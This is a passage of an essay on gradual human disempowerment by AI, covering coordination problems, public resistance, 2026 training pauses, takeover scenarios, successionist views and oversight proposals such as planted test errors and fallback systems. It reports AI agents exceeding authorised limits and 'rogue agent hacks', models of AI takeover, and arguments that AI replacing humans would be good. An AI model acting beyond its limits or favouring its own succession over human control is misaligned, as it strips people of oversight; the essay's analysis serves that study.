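Selection in the model can also be very slow. In three cases with 50 AI cycles per human generation, behaviour typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to settle near its final level after human control ended. Real developers can change an AI system's behaviour within months, so their decisions could matter much more than this kind of selection while they are still the ones making them.

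### Where the comparison breaks down

People design AI systems, train them and write the laws that govern them, none of which gorillas did for humans. People can also test a system before releasing it, study its inner workings, and delete it. They train it on human writing, so it learns a great deal about what people value, whether or not it acts on those values. The comparison with gorillas would become more accurate if AI systems designed their successors and people could no longer judge the designs.

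AI's needs also differ from people's. It doesn't eat or breathe, and it could run in deserts or in space, where few people want to live. In the competition equations, the coefficient *a* would therefore be small, but not zero, because machines on Earth use land and energy that people also have to pay for. The cheapest sites for data centres also tend to have power lines, water and roads, which are usually near people.

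Humans displace other species, but they also protect some of them. Rangers, vets and income from tourists helped raise the number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 by 2016. The total weight of wild marine mammals has risen moderately in recent decades, although it is still about 70% lower than in the 1850s. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* (2025) compared 73 sites in the Caatinga, a dry forest region in Brazil, with estimates of what once lived there. The total weight of larger mammals had fallen from an average of about 390 kilograms per site to 90, but the sites that still had the most were in protected areas.

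Gorillas and whales survived partly because some people cared about them and persuaded others to stop killing them. This shows that a dominant species can restrain itself, though often only after it has done most of the damage. Humans couldn't count on the same restraint from AI unless its goals gave similar weight to humans.

Domesticated animals show why population is a poor measure of disempowerment. Cattle alone make up 38% of the weight of all mammals, far more than all wild mammals combined. They became so numerous because they are useful to humans, but people decide where they live, when they breed and when they die. The competition equations and Lo and Zhao's model measure only the number of humans, not whether those humans decide anything. A future with 20 billion people would look like a success in either, even if AI made every important decision for them.

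### What survives

The way humans treat other species gives good reason to think AI could harm people without hating them. It doesn't establish that AI will displace people, because we can't learn from it what AI systems will pursue or whether they will escape human selection. Some animals have done well beside humans because they were useful, others because people admired them, and others because they lived where people had little reason to go. People could try to rely on any of these with AI, but they also currently control how AI is made, and no animal ever had that kind of control over humans.

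Usefulness is probably the least secure of the three. In parts of Africa, wild birds called honeyguides lead people to bees' nests. The people break the nests open and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. Both sides gain, and neither has to control the other. But in some places where people now buy sugar or keep their own bees, they no longer follow the birds.

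## Would obedient AI or public resistance stop the process?

Unlike honeyguides, which can't change the people they work with or organise when those people lose interest in them, people can try to build AI that reliably does what they want, and they can vote, strike or protest if it starts to reduce their influence. Critics of the idea of gradual disempowerment often think that either would be enough to prevent it.

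### If everyone had an obedient AI

If every AI system faithfully served its user, a woman who felt she was losing her influence could ask her AI what was happening and get an honest, expert answer, along with help acting on it. It is hard to see how billions of people with such assistants could all end up in a future that none of them wanted.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research defended a similar view in an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Wentworth thought gradual disempowerment was exactly the sort of problem that "corrigible" AI would solve, meaning AI that works as a part of its user and has no purposes of its own. He compared it to prosthetic legs, which let a person walk where she likes, rather than a sedan chair, which other people carry. He admitted that nobody yet had a technical plan for building such AI.

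Greenblatt agreed with Wentworth and suggested two reasons the paper's authors might not. They might think most people would never get an AI to represent them, even if such AI were easy to build. Or they might think humans would lose power even if everyone had one and kept control of their own property. One author replied that it was the second, since even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that people can only solve together.

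Suppose 100 firms are each deciding whether to get rid of the people who check their AI's decisions. A firm that does so earns an extra $5 million a year, but it also makes the economy a little harder for anyone to understand or correct, which costs every firm, itself included, $100,000 a year. If all 100 do it, each gains $5 million and loses $10 million. An honest AI would warn its firm about this, but it would also have to say that the firm will be $4.9 million a year better off without its checkers, whatever the other 99 do. The warning therefore gives no single firm a reason to keep its checkers. Two states racing to automate their weapons can face the same problem.

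But obedient AI could also help the firms reach an agreement. They could sign a contract that requires members to keep their checkers and takes effect only if at least 51 firms sign. With 51 members, each would give up $5 million but avoid $5.1 million of harm from its own and the other members' actions, so each would be better off than with no agreement, even if 49 firms stayed out. AI could negotiate such a contract in a day and monitor it cheaply. A member that cheated would gain $4.9 million, so a $20 million fine would deter it if inspectors had more than about a one-in-four chance of catching it.

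The author who replied to Greenblatt wasn't certain that this would fail. The author thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also compete to be the first to commit to a threat. A state with a less capable diplomat might refuse a complicated deal for fear of eventually being left powerless.

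The same author compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. Other humans care only about their own growth and security, and they get richer faster because they have no monkeys to look after. The representatives become a small, weak lobby. Companies keep bidding for the forest until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. The story is less convincing about the early stages, when the monkeys still own the forest. People now own nearly everything and run every government, so their AI representatives would start from a much stronger position, if people used them early.

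The contract between the firms also needs someone, normally the state, to collect the fines. The companies could lobby the state against the fines, and their own obedient AI would help them do it. Obedient AI therefore improves people's chances of cooperating, but it also helps their opponents.

The economist Tyler Cowen rejected the paper's argument for a different reason. He pointed out that one person already has almost no bargaining power against everybody else combined, yet everybody else rarely combines against her. He thought AI systems in China and America were similarly unlikely to join forces and would keep each other in check. This is a good reason to doubt a coordinated takeover, but gradual disempowerment can happen without AI systems coordinating. In the example of the 100 firms, competition causes the harm, and people would need to coordinate to prevent it.

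Obedience isn't guaranteed either. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Duvenaud told Wiblin that he thinks the most likely future combines both problems, with people gradually losing some of their power before alignment fails.

### Would people put up with it?

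Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe with little resistance. He finds that all of the many feedback loops in their account make the danger worse. For example, companies that get rich from AI buy political influence and use it to get richer. Jedlička argues that other feedback would counteract the danger, because people who lost their jobs or their say would get angry, organise, and perhaps force a change of course.

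New machines have often met this kind of resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. AI has already provoked hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

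The Luddites lost after the government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won limits on how studios could use AI. They won because the studios needed people to write scripts. If AI had been able to write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the strike would have cost the studios very little. Workers therefore have the most power to resist before AI can replace them, when many of them may not yet see a reason to.

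Duvenaud expects people to resist, but he thinks this could make governments less free. If 30 or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time, he told Wiblin, they could protest so effectively that the state would collapse unless it restricted them. The state would also have less reason to let people move around freely, because it wouldn't need them to get to work. He expects politicians to promise to protect human jobs, then find that competition with other countries leaves them no effective way to do it. His account partly answers Jedlička's complaint that Kulveit and colleagues hardly discuss conflict and simply assume that AI security forces would prevent a revolution, though the crackdown he describes is as speculative as the revolt.

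People might also resist each other. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the AI industry facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. Some people may defend AI because they are fond of it. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and others in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't talk. Others may turn against AI that seems to be running their lives, because people tend to fight for a freedom when they feel someone is taking it away.

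Jedlička's other main criticism is that countries differ. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of companies and public debate, while the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way everywhere, which Kulveit and colleagues' phrase "global and permanent" suggests. If one country insisted on human approval for important decisions, it would keep people who knew how to make them, and other countries could learn from it. But it might become poorer and weaker than its neighbours, and then it would need protection from them to keep its rules.

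Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which people's expectations about powerful AI change society so much that they redirect AI's development, perhaps before such AI exists. A prediction of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it, as a flood warning can lead a town to build a wall. He doesn't claim that this will happen, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before anything interrupted them. His paper gives good reasons to doubt a smooth slide into disempowerment, but it doesn't establish that resistance would be strong enough, or early enough, to stop one.

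### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect society to have much more time. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. Engineers have to turn new methods into useful products, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Where mistakes can be deadly, as in medicine, regulators and cautious managers slow adoption further.

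Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can stay in control of AI that is cleverer than they are by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI. If so, people would keep much of the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

Business surveys support them on the speed of adoption. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a finding that 88% of organisations used AI for something in 2025, but that the share using AI agents was still below 10% in almost every business function. Another estimate put generative AI's share of American working hours at 5.7% in August 2025. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but they suggest an economy that was still far from needing it to function.

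Slow adoption helps only if institutions adapt faster than people lose control. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. Over the four years he describes, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Software companies are unusually quick to adopt AI, so this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but other industries might adopt AI faster than factories adopted electricity.

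Their prediction about supervision matters more than their prediction about how quickly AI will be adopted. Electric motors could not manage factories, but AI might become better than people at supervising other AI. If it did, slow adoption would only delay the loss of control.

### What people did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter about the pace of AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow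 down alone, the same problem the 100 firms faced.

Some companies did slow down. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. By late November, OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

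At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. This time there had been no incident, but the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thought companies needed to slow down enough to develop it safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to help make future models more capable.

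A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, which is substantial if Amodei is right that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would lose about as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks the year before.

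Outsiders can't easily check any of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew when training was supposed to start, and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. The company also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests the delay didn't worry investors much, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't fully kept that promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

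Competition also limited what the companies were willing to do. Rodriguez reports that the people testing Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025, OpenAI had written in its safety rules that it might relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

Rodriguez writes that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But in September, CBS News reported that President Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration instead supported voluntary measures, including an accord that encouraged outside evaluation. An elected president made this choice, so it doesn't show that governments have lost the ability to slow AI down. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift.

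### Are people still in control?

These events fit Jedlička's account better than one in which nobody objects. Employees organised, companies stopped training runs, and politicians argued about new laws, all well before AI had taken over most work. In his terms, people's expectations about powerful AI are already affecting its development, although so far they have mostly delayed it by weeks.

But a few executives exercised most of this control. They could halt a training run because they owned the computers, and they could restart it without asking anyone. Effective control by some humans is much less than influence for humans as a whole.

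The pauses also required very little of the people who use AI. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the ones they have. A bank that relied on Claude in October could rely on it just as much during the delay. People would learn more about their dependence by withdrawing a system already in use.

The economy as a whole could probably afford to give up AI today. Suppose people use AI in 5.7% of their working hours and get 25% more done in those hours. If they had to work without it, total output would fall by about 1.4%. The loss would grow as people relied on AI for more of their work, and a government might then refuse to accept it, however many people protested.

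The pauses of 2026 show that some people can still stop AI development when they lose fairly little by stopping. The Pentagon had more to lose when it blacklisted Anthropic, and it reportedly kept using Claude.

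## What would become of people who had lost control?

People who depended on AI too much to stop it might still live well. Bales argues that even enormously powerful AI systems would disempower humans only if they controlled people or took things that people need.

AI systems might want to control people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales thinks these motives would matter only in a "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to control people but not so strong that it has little use for their work and little to fear from them. Even then, AI systems might do better to trade with people than to use force, because people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled.

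Machines could take what people need even outside this zone, because they could use the land whether or not the people living on it were useful or dangerous. Whether they would take it depends more on how much their goals require. A system that only has to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs very little. A system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals. But many systems with modest goals could together use up a great deal.

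### From comfort to hunger

In one of the mildest outcomes, people would receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living. Matthew Barnett, who also forecast that wages might fall below subsistence, objected in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that "disempowerment" could mean such a future. If the world economy became 200 times as large, 1% of it would give people twice today's income on average.

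Some people in the AI industry would choose something like this. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many in San Francisco see a "handover" to a benevolent AI as one of the better futures. As she reads him, the blogger Scott Alexander would ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it saw fit, once people were satisfied it was fully aligned. She objects that people would become comfortable dependants in a civilisation they no longer directed, and she can't see what democracy would mean there. They would also have no way to reverse the decision if the AI turned out to be less benevolent than it seemed.

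People might instead keep a territory of their own. Bales imagines humans controlling most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might allow this because they cared slightly about people, or because people had weapons that made Earth too dangerous to seize. Without such weapons, the arrangement would be much less secure. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887, much of it under treaties, but only about 48 million by 1934. The United States had changed the rules, and Native Americans couldn't stop it.

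People who had no AI providing for them and no land they could defend might go hungry even if there was plenty of food. In 1943, a famine in Bengal killed perhaps three million people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that there was enough rice, but that wartime spending drove its price beyond what rural labourers could afford. If machines bid up the price of land and energy, people without property could be in the same position. Barnett expects peaceful disempowerment to leave people comfortable, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

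### Extinction without malice

AI systems could kill everyone deliberately, for example to make a takeover easier. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, also describes how people could die without AI systems intending to kill them. Industry could keep expanding until it boiled the oceans or used up the living world for energy and materials. People would then survive only if the AI systems cared enough to make the sacrifices needed to keep them alive.

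If energy use kept growing fast enough, the heat it released would eventually boil the oceans. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, this comes to only 0.04 watts per square metre. If energy use grew by 18% a year, the rate of economic growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would reach 2,000 TW after 28 years. The extra heat would then be about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. After another 28 years it would be 400 watts per square metre, more than the Earth now absorbs from the Sun, and the oceans would eventually boil.

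Machines would probably stop expanding on Earth before then, because they need cooling too. But chips can run at 80°C, while people die within hours in humid heat far below that. The temperature at which the machines stopped could therefore be well above what people and their crops could survive.

Solar panels would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up space. A square metre of panel in a typical place produces about 36 watts, averaged over day and night, so producing 2,000 TW would take about 56 million square kilometres of panels, more than all the world's cropland and pasture. Some of them could go in deserts or at sea, but machines that had no use for farms would have no reason to use other places first.

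Pollution could do similar damage. Chipmakers clean their equipment with nitrogen trifluoride, which warms the climate about 17,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. They destroy most of it before it escapes, partly because governments and customers want them to. If an industry didn't have to satisfy governments or customers, it would clean up only the pollution that harmed its machines.

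Greenblatt thinks humanity would probably survive an AI takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Together these figures imply that if humanity survived, about a third of people would die on average. They are one researcher's judgement and don't cover how likely a takeover is.

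### Would an AI economy spare people?

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that superintelligent AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Suppose AI built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. To keep the Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that now reaches the planet. The Earth blocks a disc of light with area πr², where r is its radius. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The share it would have to give up is therefore

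πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With r at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight merely because it would lose little by doing so. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion. Earth receives about the same share of the Sun's light as $77 is of Arnault's fortune, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. People might not be able to buy the sunlight with goods either, because the AI might get more from it than from anything they could make with it.

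Yudkowsky also doubts that AI would be satisfied with a few gigawatts. If a company built an easygoing AI that did very little, the company would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort.

His reply works against anyone who argues only from the size of the solar system. But rich people do spend small shares of their wealth on things they care about slightly. Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. An AI that cared about people even a billionth as much as about everything else might spare them, if it spent in proportion to how much it cared.

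In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of MIRI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths, partly because developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat.

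AI trained on human writing might well come to care slightly about people, but nobody knows whether it would. Even if it did, it might not care about what people want, just as someone who cares slightly about pandas may keep a few in a zoo.

Sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources if its industry were already in space, but an AI economy would start on Earth, where cropland and pasture cover about a third of the land. Leaving all of that land to people would mean giving up a share about 700 million times as large as the share of sunlight lost by leaving a gap for Earth in a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Feeding people in other ways could take a smaller share. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, and if crops grown under lamps stored 1% of the electricity as food, feeding everyone would take 80 TW. That is still 4% of the output of a 2,000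 TW economy, far more than an AI with very slight concern for people would give up.

Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by something closer to a month than a year. That delay would hardly matter to an AI that had no rivals and was planning for billions of years. But if several AI economies were competing and each doubled in size every year, one that waited a month would be about 6% smaller than the others. People would be in the most danger while industry was growing fast on Earth and AI systems were still competing.

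Laws might protect people in that period. In a January 2025 forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett, like Cowen, compared humanity to a single person facing everyone else, but he said the law protects such a person. Another user, Ian Turner, asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitat. Turner also expected AI to manage capital better than people and eventually to own all of it.

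Barnett's argument is stronger for people than for dolphins, because people already have laws and AI systems might find it useful to keep them. But a legal system can protect most owners reliably and still exclude a group. For centuries, English law gave husbands control of most of what their wives owned, until married women gained the right to keep their own property in the late nineteenth century.

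*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic, arguing that groups and species with conflicting goals have often settled into a balance without catastrophe. That is true, but examples drawn from living species omit those that went extinct.

### People who would welcome a successor

Others think that AI replacing humans could be good. Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought people should be proud to be succeeded by them, as parents are when their children surpass them. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that no authority can stop researchers everywhere from working out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. Even if he is right, that doesn't show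 the result would be good.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, argues that AI systems are literally our descendants. He writes that in the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is something that resembles an earlier thing and was caused by it. Genes are only one way to pass on a resemblance, and AI inherits human culture. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulgent towards their descendants, so he thinks people should indulge AI. However, most parents indulge their children because they love them, and accepting a theory of selection can't make people love a machine.

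Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if it could spread it much further. One researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing. Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) reports that Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

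In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and isn't needed after that. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) reports that many people took this to mean that AI should replace humans, although Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many technologists reject replacement by separate machines but want to become machines themselves, for example by uploading their minds. Ordinary humans could lose their place whether their successors were separate machines or people who had become machines.

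Barnett's position is milder. In his first comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he argued that peaceful disempowerment could be good even if AI systems pursued their own goals. He pointed out that most other people gained when aristocrats lost power in the Industrial Revolution. He thinks that if AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains should count too, and that they should be as free as grown children to live their own lives, provided they do so peacefully and lawfully.

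Catalini and colleagues express the disagreement as a formula. Leaving out how they add up welfare over time, it is

W = U + λV

Catalini and colleagues add the welfare people get from what they consume to the welfare AI systems get from the resources they use, multiplying AI welfare by a weight from 0 to 1. They describe two views of this weight and don't choose between them. In the "Parasite View", it is 0 and whatever AI uses for itself is waste. In the "Successor View", it is 1 and those resources are an inheritance. Suppose people lose 10 units of welfare, all they have, while AI systems gain 12. Total welfare then rises if the weight is above 10/12, or about 0.83.

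### What they might be overlooking

The formula assumes that AI systems have welfare. If they feel nothing, V is zero, and no one is left who can enjoy the universe. If there were a 20% chance that they felt anything, the expected gain would be only 2.4 units, far less than the 10 that people lost. But this uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the successor view, because an AI civilisation could be so large that V was 1,000 units, and a 20% chance of that would be worth 200. It could also be full of suffering, in which case V would be negative.

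A commenter on *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?* argued in 2023 that even someone who cares equally about all beings might prefer human values to those of whatever AI came next. Human values at least include some concern for others, and values picked at random from everything a mind could want would probably do worse. This is a good argument against welcoming just any successor. It is weaker against Faggella, who wants a worthy one, but he would need some way to recognise it before humans gave up control.

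A handover also raises the question of consent. Teslo asks when most of humanity would agree to one, and so far nobody has asked them. Comparing AI to children doesn't solve this problem, because deciding to have a child doesn't entitle parents to decide that the child will one day run their neighbours' lives. Bales adds that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence. But it doesn't follow that people should create such a society.

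In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The accusation assumes that people should judge the matter from no particular point of view. Vox replies that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined kind and wise aliens who concluded that the universe would be better without humans, and he thought it reasonable to ask anyone who agreed whose side they were on. Loyalty to one's own group has excused terrible things, so it can't justify whatever people might want to do to AI, but refusing to be replaced is a much smaller demand than the right to dominate others.

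If AI spread across the galaxy, it could keep everyone on Earth alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. Someone who wants a worthy successor to humanity could therefore hardly consider an AI worthy if it let everyone die to save that fraction.

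## What could keep people in control?

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggested measures that might slow it down, but expected limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more people lose by obeying a limit, the more reason they have to get around it. A proposal that is sound in principle can therefore fail because nobody has a reason to adopt it, or because rivals who ignore it get ahead.

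### Measuring who decides

Measuring AI's role could help people notice a gradual loss of control and respond to it, but wouldn't itself stop the loss. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares that go to labour and capital. They would also track what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

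The share of decisions made by AI can be a misleading measure of how much it controls. Suppose AI at a bank approves 990 loans of $10,000 each, while managers approve ten loans of $10 million each. AI makes 99% of the decisions but controls only 9% of the money. Anyone counting decisions would also have to choose whether to count one as the AI's or the manager's when AI recommended a loan and a manager signed it. AI's share of GDP is also hard to calculate. If a lawyer with an AI assistant writes twice as many contracts, her firm's accounts won't show how much of the extra output came from the AI.

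It is easier to count how often people override AI, but the count is hard to interpret unless someone plants bad recommendations to see whether people catch them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies do this for their most important decisions and report the results. American airport security already projects fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must analyse test samples whose contents they don't know. The results may somewhat overstate how well reviewers normally catch errors, since reviewers are more careful when they suspect a test.

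Efforts to keep people in control could sensibly start with AI companies, because these companies have already handed much of their checking to automated systems. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged records, or no more than about one in a million of all records. People still set the main research directions and approve important releases.

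Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how long people take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, the review would take almost two years. A company would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster.

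The paper recommends that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, write a common standard for reporting test results. The tests would cost little compared with training a model. But a company that published bad results could lose customers to one that published nothing, so the standard would probably have to be compulsory. Outside inspectors would also need proper access. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted.

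Cotra's count of the people the AI production stack still needs would measure bargaining power, which these tests leave out. But AI might need tens of millions of people and still make all the decisions, as in the society of workers with earpieces that Cotra and Lee imagined. Employment statistics are a poor substitute for the count, because they show how many people work in chip factories but not how many of those workers machines could replace.

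### Keeping people necessary

Governments could preserve some of that bargaining power by reserving certain jobs in power stations, chip factories and robot factories for people. As long as this rule held, an AI economy could not become self-sufficient. *Embodied AI* (2025) suggests that governments consider closing some areas of work to robots. Moon and Boudreaux recommend a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as those about infrastructure, and Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they will never delegate.

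The wages would be affordable. A million reserved jobs at $100,000 a year would cost $100 billion, or about a thousandth of the world's output. Slower work would be a bigger problem. Suppose an automated economy could grow by 18% a year, but human crews in its factories reduced this to 14.4%. After 20 years, it would be only a little over half the size of a rival that started equal and used no human crews. A country that feared its rivals would find that very hard to accept, so the rule would need international agreement. Only a few countries can make the most advanced chips, so the number of essential parties would be small.

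Roles reserved for people could also become a formality. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that organisations may keep people involved in decisions only to take the blame, and that people who get too many approval requests may start granting them out of habit. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is real only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and refuse. A law that only required more signatures could therefore weaken control by leaving people less time to consider each one.

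Repairing turbines is a more substantial job than signing forms. But if machines could do the repairs and only the law stopped them, a strike would work only while somebody enforced the law. After that, the workers' bargaining power would last about as long as it took to replace them. The crew of a power station with no equipment that robots could operate could shut it down for six months if converting it took that long, but would achieve almost nothing by striking if the conversion took an afternoon.

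Reserving a large number of ordinary jobs for people costs more than reserving a few very powerful ones, but it is safer because a small group is easier to coerce than millions of workers in many countries. The workers would be safer still if they didn't rely on the AI economy for food and protection.

### Keeping withdrawal possible

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation need not be permanent. If they are right, people could safely delegate a great deal to AI, as long as they could take back what they had delegated.

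Power grids provide an example of people taking control back from machines. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and locked the operators out of their computers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

Switching a circuit breaker is much simpler than taking over an AI system's decisions. If AI balanced the output of millions of solar panels and batteries every second, no crew could do it by hand. But a fallback doesn't have to be as good as the AI. A simpler grid that powered hospitals and water pumps, and homes for a few hours a day, could keep people safe while engineers fixed or replaced the AI system.

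Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The most convincing test would be to switch the AI off for a while. If a firm would lose 60% of its output without AI, switching it off for one day a year would reduce annual output by about 0.16%. The firm might get through a single day by postponing work, so a longer test would reveal more, but a month without AI would reduce annual output by about 5%.

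Firms would also have to keep people who could do the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) suggests that they continue hiring beginners in teams that use a lot of AI, and set aside time to check what the AI produces. Competition makes this difficult. If the fruit wholesaler with a 3% profit margin spent 1% of its sales on keeping its buyers and telephone desk, it would lose a third of its profit, while a rival that closed its desk would avoid that loss.

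A rule for the whole industry would solve this problem, though fruit would be slightly more expensive. North American grid operators already work under such a rule. They must have plans for restarting the grid after a blackout, and at least once every three years they must test the power stations that can start without outside electricity. No operator can get ahead by skipping the tests. But software companies, unlike grid operators, have foreign rivals that could take their customers.

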